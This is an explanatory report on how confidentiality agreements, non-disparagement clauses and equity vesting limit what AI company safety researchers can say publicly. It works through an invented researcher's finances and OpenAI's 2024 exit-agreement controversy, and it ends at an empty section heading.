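# Non-disparagement agreements, equity and confidentiality as limits on what AI safety staff can say in public

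## The contracts and share grants that bind AI company staff

Companies that build advanced AI employ safety researchers to find out what a new model can do, how it might cause harm and whether the company's safeguards work. These researchers see test results before anyone outside does, and some results never become public. Outsiders have little other information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 leading developers on openness in 2024. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what they did to reduce them.

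Contracts, share grants and the employer's power to dismiss all limit what AI safety researchers can say in public. The subject became widely known in May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Most of the terms that bind AI staff are much more ordinary, and companies in every industry have business reasons for them. To show how the terms fit together, this section follows Hanna, an invented safety researcher, from job offer to departure at an AI company that has not yet listed its shares on a stock exchange.

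### What Hanna signs when she joins

Hanna's job offer comes with a confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA (non-disclosure agreement), in which she promises not to reveal the company's non-public information. William Saunders, who signed an open letter by AI company staff in June 2024, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in a commentary on the letter, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Saunders defines trade secrets as facts about how systems work that would let another organisation replicate them, so that the company loses its advantage, and confidential information as anything non-public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that would be of no use to a competitor. A typical agreement protects both. Companies want this protection because a rival could save months of work by learning how they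 train their models, and researchers change employers often.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover opinions and true statements as well as secrets, whereas an NDA does not by itself forbid criticism. The Muse, a careers site, describes these clauses as not uncommon in contracts that people sign when hired, often next to a promise not to work for competitors, though people mostly associate them with leaving a job. Zippia, another careers site, says a new employee might also find one in stock and benefits agreements, so Hanna would have to read the paperwork for her shares as well as her employment contract.

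How much a non-disparagement clause forbids depends on its wording. According to Achkar Law, a Canadian law firm, a narrow clause restricts only false statements intended to do harm, while a broad one may restrict any negative statement, true or not, about the employer's management, products or business practices. Defamation generally requires a false statement, but the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins advises employers that many American courts have held that a truthful statement can disparage. The clause protects the company's standing with customers, investors and recruits, which an insider can damage more easily than a stranger can.

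An employee can breach an NDA without breaching a non-disparagement agreement, and vice versa. Suppose Hanna, an employee, posts online, "Our next model finished training last week and passed every safety test." She has praised the company but breached her NDA by revealing two non-public facts. Suppose she instead posts, "The safety policy on the company's website is too vague to stop anything, and I don't trust the people in charge of it." She has revealed nothing confidential, because the policy is public and the rest is opinion, but a broad non-disparagement clause would still forbid the post.

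The warnings that outsiders would most want to hear tend to breach both the non-disparagement clause and the confidentiality clause. For example, the statement "The company released its last model after the model failed a safety test" is both damaging and non-public. A company can therefore drop one clause and keep most of its protection through the other. If it drops the non-disparagement clause, staff may call the company reckless, but they are still not allowed to give the facts that would lead anyone to believe them.

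### How shares become hers

Hanna's pay includes a grant of 4,800 shares, which she earns by staying. The shares she has already earned are called vested equity. The rest are unvested equity, which she loses if she leaves before a set date. Her grant vests over four years with a one-year cliff, meaning that nothing vests in the first year. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, writes that startup employees usually wait one year for the first 25%. On those terms, Hanna gets 1,200 shares on her first anniversary and, if the rest vest in equal monthly steps, 100 a month after that.

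| Hanna leaves after | Shares she keeps | Shares she loses |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | 4,800 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 30 months | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| 48 months | 4,800 | 0 |

At $100 a share, she loses $180,000 in unvested equity if she leaves after 30 months. She normally loses the same amount whether she resigns or the company dismisses her, so a dispute over something she said can be expensive even if her contract has no clause about speech.

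Companies use vesting to keep people from leaving. Technology companies add a cliff to avoid granting stock to people who leave quickly or do not work out, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Competition for AI researchers has led some companies to shorten or drop it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, and that Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. OpenAI wanted to encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first shares arrived, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). With no cliff and the same monthly steps, Hanna would keep 1,100 shares if she left after 11 months, but she would still lose the other 3,700.

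### Why vested shares are not yet money

While a company is private, its stock does not trade on an exchange, and the company controls who may buy it. OpenAI (2025) warns in a public notice that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. The notice counts a pledge as a transfer, so shareholders also need consent to use their stock as security for a loan. Before its listing, Anthropic (2026) had a similar rule in its bylaws, which voided any sale that the board of directors had not approved.

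Neither company was unusual in this. Most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, as Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) notes. They often also have a right of first refusal, which lets the company buy the shares on the terms an outside buyer has offered. One reason for such rules, given in OpenAI's notice, is that American securities law restricts the resale of privately offered shares. Private companies also want to choose their owners, and both notices warn buyers about sellers who have no right to sell.

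Hanna can therefore own $300,000 of vested stock and be unable to pay a lawyer with it. One way to get cash for the shares is a tender offer, which lets holders of a private company's shares sell them, usually at a fixed price. The company generally decides when to hold one and who may take part.

A stock market listing removes the need for permission to sell shares, though seldom at once. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing when they may not sell, because selling many shares at once could push the price down. Listing does not speed up vesting either. Employees' shares remain subject to vesting even after the company has registered them for public sale, according to the model prospectus text in *Shares Eligible for Future Sale* from Cooley, a law firm that advises on listings.

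Anthropic's Class A stock had no public market before its listing, according to the company's October *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 18 November 2026. That day, current and former staff, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further batches, which are not limited to staff, bring the total that can be sold to about 1.6 billion shares by early February 2027, and the rest become sellable in stages over about a year. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion. That is an average of almost $44 million each, although a few very large holdings could make the average much higher than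 a typical employee's holding.

Sums like these create a conflict of interest even without a contract term. An employee who warns the public, including investors, that the company is dangerous may lower the value of her own savings. But someone who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to lose a job, which Hanna cannot. The companies now differ in how freely staff can sell their shares. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as having gone public in June 2026 and expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Until it does, OpenAI's staff need the company's consent to sell.

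### What Hanna signs when she leaves

Hanna resigns after 30 months, and the company offers her an exit agreement, a contract for departing employees. Such agreements usually include a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, and sometimes a non-disparagement clause. In exchange, Hanna receives severance, which is money or benefits beyond what she has already earned. Her 3,000 vested shares would normally not be part of the agreement, because she already owns them.

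The company is paying for certainty that no lawsuit will follow. In *Two Can Keep a Secret… If the Contract Holds Up*, the law firm Foley & Lardner argues that keeping the terms secret can benefit both parties, because the employer can settle a meritless claim without publicity and the employee knows that the complaint will not follow her to later jobs. That argument fits a dispute about pay or a difficult manager, but it is weaker when the complaint concerns a danger to people outside the company, who have no part in the negotiation.

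Hanna can refuse to sign and give up the severance, or she can ask for a narrower definition of disparagement. If she signs and later breaks the promise, she may have to repay the money, and Achkar Law also mentions damages and court orders to stop talking. Because she can't be sure how a judge would interpret "disparage", she may decide to avoid the subject entirely. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning silence caused by fear of a penalty that might never be imposed. Her NDA ordinarily stays in force after she leaves, whether or not she signs the exit agreement.

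### Who hears the warning

Whether these promises matter depends on whom Hanna tells. The table gives the usual position in the United States, but contracts and laws vary.

| Audience | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause | Legal protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and directors | Seldom an obstacle | Seldom an obstacle | Under some laws, for some subjects |
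| Regulators | Applies on paper, but the law makes exceptions | Same | Strongest here |
| Outside experts | Applies in full | Applies if the wording is broad | Little |
| The public | Applies in full | Applies in full | Little |

A company's raising-concerns policy sets out in writing how staff report problems internally and what protection they get. Staff who go to regulators rely instead on whistleblower protection, a legal bar on punishing people who report certain matters to certain recipients. Bommasani and colleagues note that such protection tends to require both an appropriate topic and the established reporting channel. A researcher who takes an appropriate topic to a journalist may therefore have no protection.

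An ordinary NDA treats telling an outside expert the same as telling a newspaper, even though an academic or an independent testing group could check a technical claim and keep the details private. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter, complained that broad confidentiality agreements left its signatories able to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

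### Why safety staff are an unusual case

Suppose Hanna's tests suggest that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and the company releases it anyway, against its own published policy. Unlike an accountant who discovers forged invoices, she may have no document to show and no broken law to report. Many whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may break no law, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. The signatories of the 2024 letter similarly complained that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

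Some American whistleblower rules protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", even if no law has been broken. That test is harder to apply to an AI model than to a physical hazard such as a cracked dam. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper about how a government-run AI programme might work, explains that people cannot easily determine in advance what harm a powerful system will do or when, and that experts disagree about the risk. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Such a rule would let staff report dangers whose likelihood they cannot establish. It would also protect sincere people who turn out to be wrong, and the company would bear any harm from their disclosures.

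Disclosing the evidence can also do harm. A full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, and a description of how testers got past a safeguard would show attackers where it is weak. Other details would reveal the company's methods to competitors. So Hanna can speak in general terms, which the public can't check, or she can give particulars, which would break her contract and might do harm.

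*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), which first appeared in 2019, describes an earlier version of this problem, in which companies use trade secrecy to keep the people affected by an algorithm from examining it. Katyal accepts that some decisions have to stay opaque so that nobody can game them, but argues that accountability is impossible without some transparency. Katyal looks to whistleblowers to provide it and points to an exception for them in a 2016 federal trade-secrets law.

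The contracts also cover more information than there are good reasons to keep secret. Bommasani and colleagues believe that AI companies could disclose more with little or no harm to security or trade secrets, because the industry's disclosure practices are still immature. Saunders' distinction supports the same conclusion. An email in which an executive overrules the safety team to meet a launch date is confidential under a standard NDA, even if it contains no instructions for making a weapon and nothing a rival could copy.

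## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Exit agreements do not normally affect vested shares, but OpenAI required staff who resigned to sign a general release to keep the equity they had earned. The release included a promise, with no end date, not to disparage the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the provision under which they could lose their equity dated from 2019.

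Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made OpenAI's exit agreement public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Both leaders of OpenAI's team for long-term AI safety resigned that week. Five days later, Vox published a second article by Piper, along with exit papers and the contract that governed employees' equity.

### How OpenAI held its employees' equity

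OpenAI employees held units rather than ordinary shares. The units were in Aestas Management Company, LLC, a member of Aestas, LLC, and carried a right to part of any future profits. The rules are in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023). Its cover carried a notice that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. Employees could therefore expect to make money from their units mainly by selling them to an investor.

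The standard vesting schedule was the same as Hanna's. The unusual part was how much control OpenAI kept over units after they had vested.

| Clause | What OpenAI could do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5(c) | Cancel all of a leaver's units | The leaver had not signed a general release within 60 days |
| 7.5(d) | Cancel all of a leaver's units | OpenAI had removed the holder on certain grounds, such as a good-faith judgement that keeping the holder as a full member would be "materially adverse" to the company |
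| 7.8(g) | Buy out a leaver's units at fair market value | At any time |
| 7.9 | Decide who could sell in a tender offer, how many units, when and at what price | At every tender offer |

Holders also needed the company's consent to transfer units in any other way, so a tender offer was the only realistic way to turn them into cash. Losing a job was not enough by itself to trigger clause 7.5(d), although Vox describes it as covering any employee whom OpenAI dismissed. But OpenAI decided whether one of the clause's grounds applied, and a company might well judge that a former researcher who was warning the press about its products was bad for its interests.

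### How the release became a promise of silence

Clause 7.5(c) required departing employees to release any claims over events up to the day they left. It did not mention criticism, but it required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could write the document itself and add whatever other promises it wanted.

In the covering letter it sent to people who resigned, OpenAI (2024) told anyone with vested units that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The release had 25 numbered paragraphs, two of them blank. Someone who had read the equity contract on joining and remembered the condition could reasonably have expected only a waiver of claims.

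A contract normally binds people only if each side gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. In an ordinary exit agreement, the employer gives severance. In paragraph 1 of its agreement, OpenAI offered only that the employee would "retain" units that had already vested. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, signed the release and went on to lead research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post, Barnes took legal advice after signing and understood from it that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

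OpenAI could argue in response that employees had never owned their units outright, because they had accepted them under grant agreements that already required a release. This argument supports the waiver of claims better than the promise of silence, which the agreements did not mention. Few departing employees would have wanted to challenge it with most of their savings at stake.

The waiver covered claims for wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing under federal or state law. Departing employees could still give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money they might receive from OpenAI as a result. Restrictions of this kind later led to a complaint to the US securities regulator.

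### What a signatory could not say

Under the non-disparagement clause in paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, lawyers and equity holders. It contained no exception for true statements or opinions. Hanna's post saying that she did not trust the people in charge of safety would probably have breached it.

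The phrase "reasonably calculated to harm" left some room to argue about what the clause covered. When signing, Barnes had assumed that it could not cover reasonable or factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI could sue someone for saying something true. A cautious person could not rely on that assumption, since "derogatory" has no fixed boundary and the company would decide whether to sue.

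In the same paragraph the employee promised not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers, vendors or investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treats this as a ban on doing almost anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed the release, replied that this was a misreading and that the wording was meant to stop people from poaching business relationships. The authors added a note acknowledging the objection and said they were not confident that Hilton was wrong.

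Paragraph 14 had no expiry date, and Piper describes the ban as lifelong. The ban had exceptions for court orders, legal obligations and rights under the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law that protects employees who act together, mainly over pay and working conditions. None clearly covered a public warning about a dangerous model.

Under paragraph 10, the employee agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and could discuss them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If one of those people repeated them, the employee was liable. Saying "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" would have revealed a term, so signatories could not explain their silence. Outsiders could therefore mistake that silence for contentment, and current staff had no easy way to learn what terms they would face when they left.

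If leavers broke these promises, paragraph 11 allowed OpenAI to seek damages, a court order and its legal costs, and to take back the equity. Their units therefore remained at risk even after they signed. The agreement sent most disputes to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, and the losing side would generally pay the winner's legal fees.

The release also repeated the duty to protect proprietary information, which it defined as including OpenAI's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". Each employee's original confidentiality agreement stayed in force.

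### Seven days to decide

The covering letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release, but paragraph 24 made it void if they did not sign within seven. Anyone who missed the seven-day deadline had to get another copy from OpenAI before the 60 days ran out, because they could keep their units only if OpenAI accepted a signed release.

Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases it reviewed. One former employee asked for another week and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative answered, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone. Anyone who signed also confirmed, in paragraph 9, that they had acted without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

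Most people signed, according to Vox. When one former employee declined and went to a lawyer, OpenAI replaced the threat that he could lose his units. In later papers, it warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales that OpenAI arranged.

The new threat was almost as serious for the person leaving, because units that cannot be sold are worth little until the company lists its shares or pays out profits. But OpenAI could defend it more easily, since clause 7.9 already let the company choose who could sell, and excluding a holder did not cancel their units. As Vox points out, OpenAI could keep someone from ever selling and still truthfully say that it had never taken back vested equity.

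Vox consulted four specialists in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Non-disparagement clauses were much more common, and Anthropic had them in some of its severance agreements.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He refused to sign the exit agreement OpenAI offered him. The equity units he risked losing were worth nearly $2 million, by AIWI's account, and made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

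He expected to lose them. Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed that he had to give up what would probably have become a huge sum to leave without signing. Because he had not signed, paragraph 10 did not apply to him, so he could say publicly that the agreement existed and that he had refused it.

He was still under his original confidentiality agreement, so refusing to sign the exit agreement left him free to give his opinion but little else. In June 2024, when he and other AI company staff published the open letter on the right to warn, he told *The New York Times* that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing to be the first there". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also quotes the remark. It disclosed nothing confidential, but it would clearly have breached paragraph 14 had he signed.

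Kokotajlo seems to have kept his units. OpenAI told former staff later in May that it had not cancelled anyone's units, whether or not they had signed. But when he made his decision, the company had told him in writing that he could keep them only if he signed. His choice is good evidence of what the threat could cost someone who believed it. It is weaker evidence of how other leavers made their decisions, since some had no equity and others had savings or had already sold their units.

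### Altman's apology and the signed documents

OpenAI did not answer Piper in time for the first article. After publication, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. The spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality," when asked about that.

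Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day, 18 May. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote that it should never have been in any document. He said the company had not used it and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Altman took the blame, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said a team had already been correcting the standard paperwork for about a month, and former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him to have it fixed.

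Kwon gave staff a similar account in an internal message that Vox obtained. Kwon wrote that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and added, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me."

The documents that Vox published on 22 May make these accounts harder to accept. The covering letter with the 60-day warning carries the names of Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president responsible for staff. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Altman's signature appears three times on the last page of the equity contract, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members.

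Altman signed a contract that let OpenAI cancel vested units. He may not have read clause 7.5(c), since chief executives sometimes sign long documents that their lawyers have prepared. The contract also mentions only a release of claims, so he may not have known that OpenAI was using the clause to obtain promises of silence. It is harder to believe that he was unaware of any power to cancel equity. In his apology, he described that power as part of the exit papers and did not mention that the equity contract contained it too.

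Kwon's position is more awkward, because the warning in the letter is a single plain sentence and the part a departing employee with vested units would most need to notice. Perhaps Kwon meant that nobody had thought about its effect until the spring of 2024. When Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the equity contract without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon instead apologised for the distress to "great people who have worked hard for us" and said the company was working to fix the problem.

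Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff about the agreements at a regular company meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

In a fuller statement that evening, OpenAI repeated that it had never taken away vested equity and never would, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, except those in mutual agreements. It said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then, and that the language did not reflect its values. OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's units, but a company seldom has to carry out a threat that persuades nearly everybody to sign.

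### The memo of 23 May 2024

OpenAI wrote to former employees the next day and shared the message with current staff. In the memo, which CNBC (2024) saw, OpenAI told each recipient that "you may have been informed" that keeping vested units required a release with a non-disparagement provision. OpenAI said it had not cancelled any vested units and promised not to, whether or not the person had signed. It also undertook not to enforce non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms in other contracts. Non-solicitation terms restrict leavers from recruiting former colleagues.

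The memo did not release every former employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI confirmed releasing "a majority" of them. The exception was for people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Piper, in a comment on the LessWrong post, said that this group included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's departing chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Hilton guessed that it meant the original Anthropic group and a handful of other senior people. If they are right, the exception applied to few people, but these included some of those who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

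The wording also varied between recipients. OpenAI told some that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That statement covered the whole document, including its secrecy clause, but expressed only an intention. A message to a former employee who had been at OpenAI in 2017, before it granted equity, gave a release from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. OpenAI emailed Barnes that it would release her from the same two provisions, but not from the rest of the agreement.

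Barnes questioned what such an email was worth, because paragraph 19 of the release allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. But paragraph 19 treats a waiver, in which one side gives up a right, separately from an amendment, and it does not clearly require both signatures for a waiver. Courts can also stop a company from going back on an assurance that someone has reasonably relied on. OpenAI would probably have had difficulty suing a former employee after sending these messages, and trying would have made it look terrible. Still, a former employee would have had to pay a lawyer to find out whether the messages protected them.

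The confidentiality agreements remained in place, as did OpenAI's powers to choose who took part in tender offers and to buy out a former employee's units. Vox had called on the company to promise not to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising it. The parts of the memo that CNBC and Bloomberg quote don't include that promise. CNBC (2024) reported in June that former employees were still worried about how much control OpenAI had over shares worth millions of dollars to them.

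### Five releases among more than 500 names

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* gives an incomplete list of former staff, compiled to find out who was free to speak, and estimates that more than 500 might have signed the agreements. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. The post separately counts seven who had publicly reported not being subject to the terms. Kokotajlo was one of the seven, and others had refused to sign or had never received the agreement.

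The title refers to warrant canaries, which are public statements by a company that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If the statement disappears, readers can guess that an order has arrived. The authors hoped that, in a similar way, the silence of some former staff would become more informative as more of the others said they were free to speak.

They were most concerned about people who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI, including officials at the American and British AI safety institutes and the head of governance at Apollo Research, a testing organisation. They argued that nobody could fully trust such a person's assessment of OpenAI if a secret contract forbade an unfavourable one. After receiving some answers to their appeal, they took four people off their list of concerns. Three had reported never signing, and the fourth was Barnes.

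The five people had each received a release and chosen to announce it, so five is the minimum number OpenAI released, and it could have released almost everyone. Five out of 500 is 1%, but this is not the share of signers released, because the 500 were people who might have signed, and some had not. For example, one former employee who commented on the post had left before reaching the vesting cliff and never had vested equity to protect.

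Piper thought this had happened. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the memo later told her they were free, and many others confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get one, but in every case she knew of, they got a release by asking OpenAI's human resources department. Her sources were not a random sample, since they were all willing to talk to a journalist. But she had heard from nobody OpenAI had left out, and she thought it reasonably likely that such a person would have contacted her anonymously.

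Hilton suggested that some people released from the ban on criticism stayed silent because they still feared retaliation, that some were taking their time, and that many did not want to join a controversy or criticise their old employer. The former employee from 2017 said that the release message lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so announcing the release seemed to breach that duty. He or she had to write to human resources for permission to mention that the agreement had existed.

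The list also can't show how much criticism the agreements prevented. Barnes wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. Having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She thought confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over people's careers did more to discourage criticism. Hilton believed some signatories might have felt quite constrained, while others might never have noticed the clause. Both were willing to discuss the matter in public, so they may differ from the people the agreements silenced most effectively.

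### Exit terms and share sales since the memo

OpenAI confirmed on 23 May 2024 that it had removed the non-disparagement wording from its standard exit contract. It might still agree such terms with an individual, for example in settling a dispute. Most of the publicly known later changes relate to the sale of units.

A researcher who resigned from OpenAI in protest could expect worse terms in its tender offers than current staff, even after signing everything. The company held three rounds between mid-2021 and March 2024, and former employees typically sold months after current ones, according to CNBC. In at least two rounds, a former employee could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while the limit for current employees was $10 million.

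OpenAI reversed several of these rules in June 2024, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes. In a document sent through its equity software, the company promised current and former staff the same sales limit. It said it would not enforce the clause that let it buy out units at fair market value and would revise the contracts to match. It also stopped excluding former employees who worked for competitors. A month earlier, a spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had historically "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work".

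If holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would still favor current staff by reducing the amount that former staff could sell. As CNBC describes the document, OpenAI also kept its control over tender offers and changed only how it would use it, so former staff were relying on a policy that the company could change again.

Later share sales were more generous to former employees. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock, and Fortune (2024) reports that each eligible holder could sell up to $10 million. Sellers needed stock units that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier, and current staff had priority if the offer was oversubscribed. Fortune notes that under the looser rules, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders might have been able to sell any OpenAI shares they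 held. The old policy could have excluded them because they worked for a competitor.

A share sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion was open to current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, according to Fortune (2025). The rule did not concern speech, but it would have excluded a safety researcher who resigned after 18 months, regardless of how much of her equity had vested.

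OpenAI held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 that let employees give units to charity and receive a tax benefit. Internal messages had described future rounds as likely to be for active employees only. Field's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reports that in November 2025 the company told both current and former staff with eligible shares that they could donate. Employees had sold units for about $430 each the month before, according to HR Grapevine.

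Being able to donate equity can matter to people who want to judge OpenAI independently. The company did not let Barnes donate her units or give them to a colleague. In September 2021 she instead made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of their eventual value. She sold all her equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR, and would have sold sooner if OpenAI had offered more opportunities.

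## How unvested and hard-to-sell shares discourage speaking out

By the end of May 2024, OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested units and had dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. A researcher who criticised the company could still lose a great deal of money. If she left, she would lose her unvested shares. She might have to wait longer than her former colleagues to sell the rest, and their value depended partly on the company's reputation, which her criticism could damage. Equity can discourage criticism in this way at any company that pays its staff in shares, even if no contract mentions speech and nobody intended it.

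### What a public warning would cost Hanna

Hanna, the invented researcher, has worked for 30 months at a company that is still private. At $100 a share, she has $300,000 of vested shares and $180,000 of unvested ones. She plans to resign and publish a warning. Her expected financial loss is:

> Cost of speaking = (vested value × chance of losing it) + unvested value + (vested value she keeps × discount for delayed sale)

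The formula uses Hanna's own estimate of the chance, which may be far from the true one. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that the company will find a way to take back her vested shares. That costs her $30,000 on average. She is certain to lose her $180,000 of unvested shares because she is leaving. She also expects the company to leave her out of its next tender offer. She would accept 20% less to have the money now, so the delay costs her $54,000 on the $270,000 she expects to keep. Her total expected loss is $264,000.

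The discount should cover only the extra delay that speaking out causes, because a colleague who keeps quiet also has to wait for a tender offer.

The table repeats the calculation for other points in her career, using the same share price. The rows for a listed company apply only if the lock-up has ended, the company can't take back her vested shares, and she can sell them whenever she likes.

| Hanna's position | Vested | Unvested | Believed chance of loss | Discount for delay | Cost of speaking |
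|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months, private, before a one-year cliff | $0 | $480,000 | – | – | $480,000 |
| 30 months, private | $300,000 | $180,000 | 10% | 20% | $264,000 |
| 48 months, private | $480,000 | $0 | 10% | 20% | $134,400 |
| 30 months, listed | $300,000 | $180,000 | 0% | 0% | $180,000 |
| 48 months, listed | $480,000 | $0 | 0% | 0% | $0 |

Her loss is largest before the cliff, but $480,000 overstates it because she would have had to work another 37 months to earn the full amount. Another AI company might also give her a new grant. She is more likely to bear the full loss if she moves to a university, a charity or a government institute, or if her warning makes other companies reluctant to hire her.

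At 11 months, waiting one more month earns Hanna 1,200 shares, worth $120,000, but at 30 months it earns her only 100 shares, worth $10,000. The cliff therefore gives her a strong reason to postpone a warning, which may then come too late if the company is about to release the model she is worried about. Without a cliff, each month's delay would earn her $10,000 throughout the four years.

A rising share price increases the cost even without a new grant. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion about three months later, according to The Next Web. If Hanna's shares had risen in the same proportion, her $180,000 of unvested equity would have become about $457,000. The price per share would have risen somewhat less, because part of the increase was new investors' money. Most technology companies also give new grants to people they want to keep, so a valued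 researcher may never reach the point shown in the last row of the table.

If Hanna instead speaks out and tries to keep her job, her expected loss of unvested equity is its value multiplied by the chance of dismissal. At a 5% chance, that part of the cost falls from $180,000 to $9,000. The expected cost is therefore quite low for staff who feel secure in their jobs, but higher for someone whose manager already dislikes her.

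### Why a threat that is probably empty can still deter

Suppose Hanna's company has a contract term that might let it cancel vested shares. It has never used the term, and she thinks it probably never will. Leaving aside the other consequences of speaking out, suppose she would give up to $15,000 to be able to speak freely. If her shares are worth $300,000, she will stay quiet if she thinks the chance of cancellation is above 5%. If they are worth $3 million, a chance above 0.5% is enough, so the threat can silence staff with more valuable shares even when they think cancellation is less likely.

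The average loss also understates how much people would give up to avoid risking nearly everything they own. Economists often model caution by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI units made up 85% of his family's wealth. Suppose Hanna's vested shares make up the same proportion of hers. A 10% chance of losing them is an average loss of 8.5% of her wealth. Under the economists' assumption, she would give up about 17% of her wealth, twice the average loss, to avoid the risk.

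She has almost no way to find out how likely the company is to enforce the term. If nobody has defied the company, there are no past cases to learn from. A lawyer can tell her whether a court would probably uphold the term, but not whether the company would try to enforce it. This uncertainty can deter her without the company spending money or deciding what it would do. To remove the deterrent, the company would have to convince her that the chance of enforcement is close to zero, and a binding change to the contract does that better than a statement that it has no plans to enforce the term.

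Someone who fears exclusion from tender offers might look for a private buyer instead. Before Anthropic's listing, some investors got around its resale rules by signing side agreements with authorised shareholders. Axios describes such agreements as nearly impossible for a company to police, and it expected Anthropic to enforce its rules lightly, partly because legal disputes could have delayed the listing. A former employee could perhaps have raised cash this way, but she would have given the company a reason to act against her just as she was about to criticise it.

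### Shared rewards and the evidence on whistleblowing

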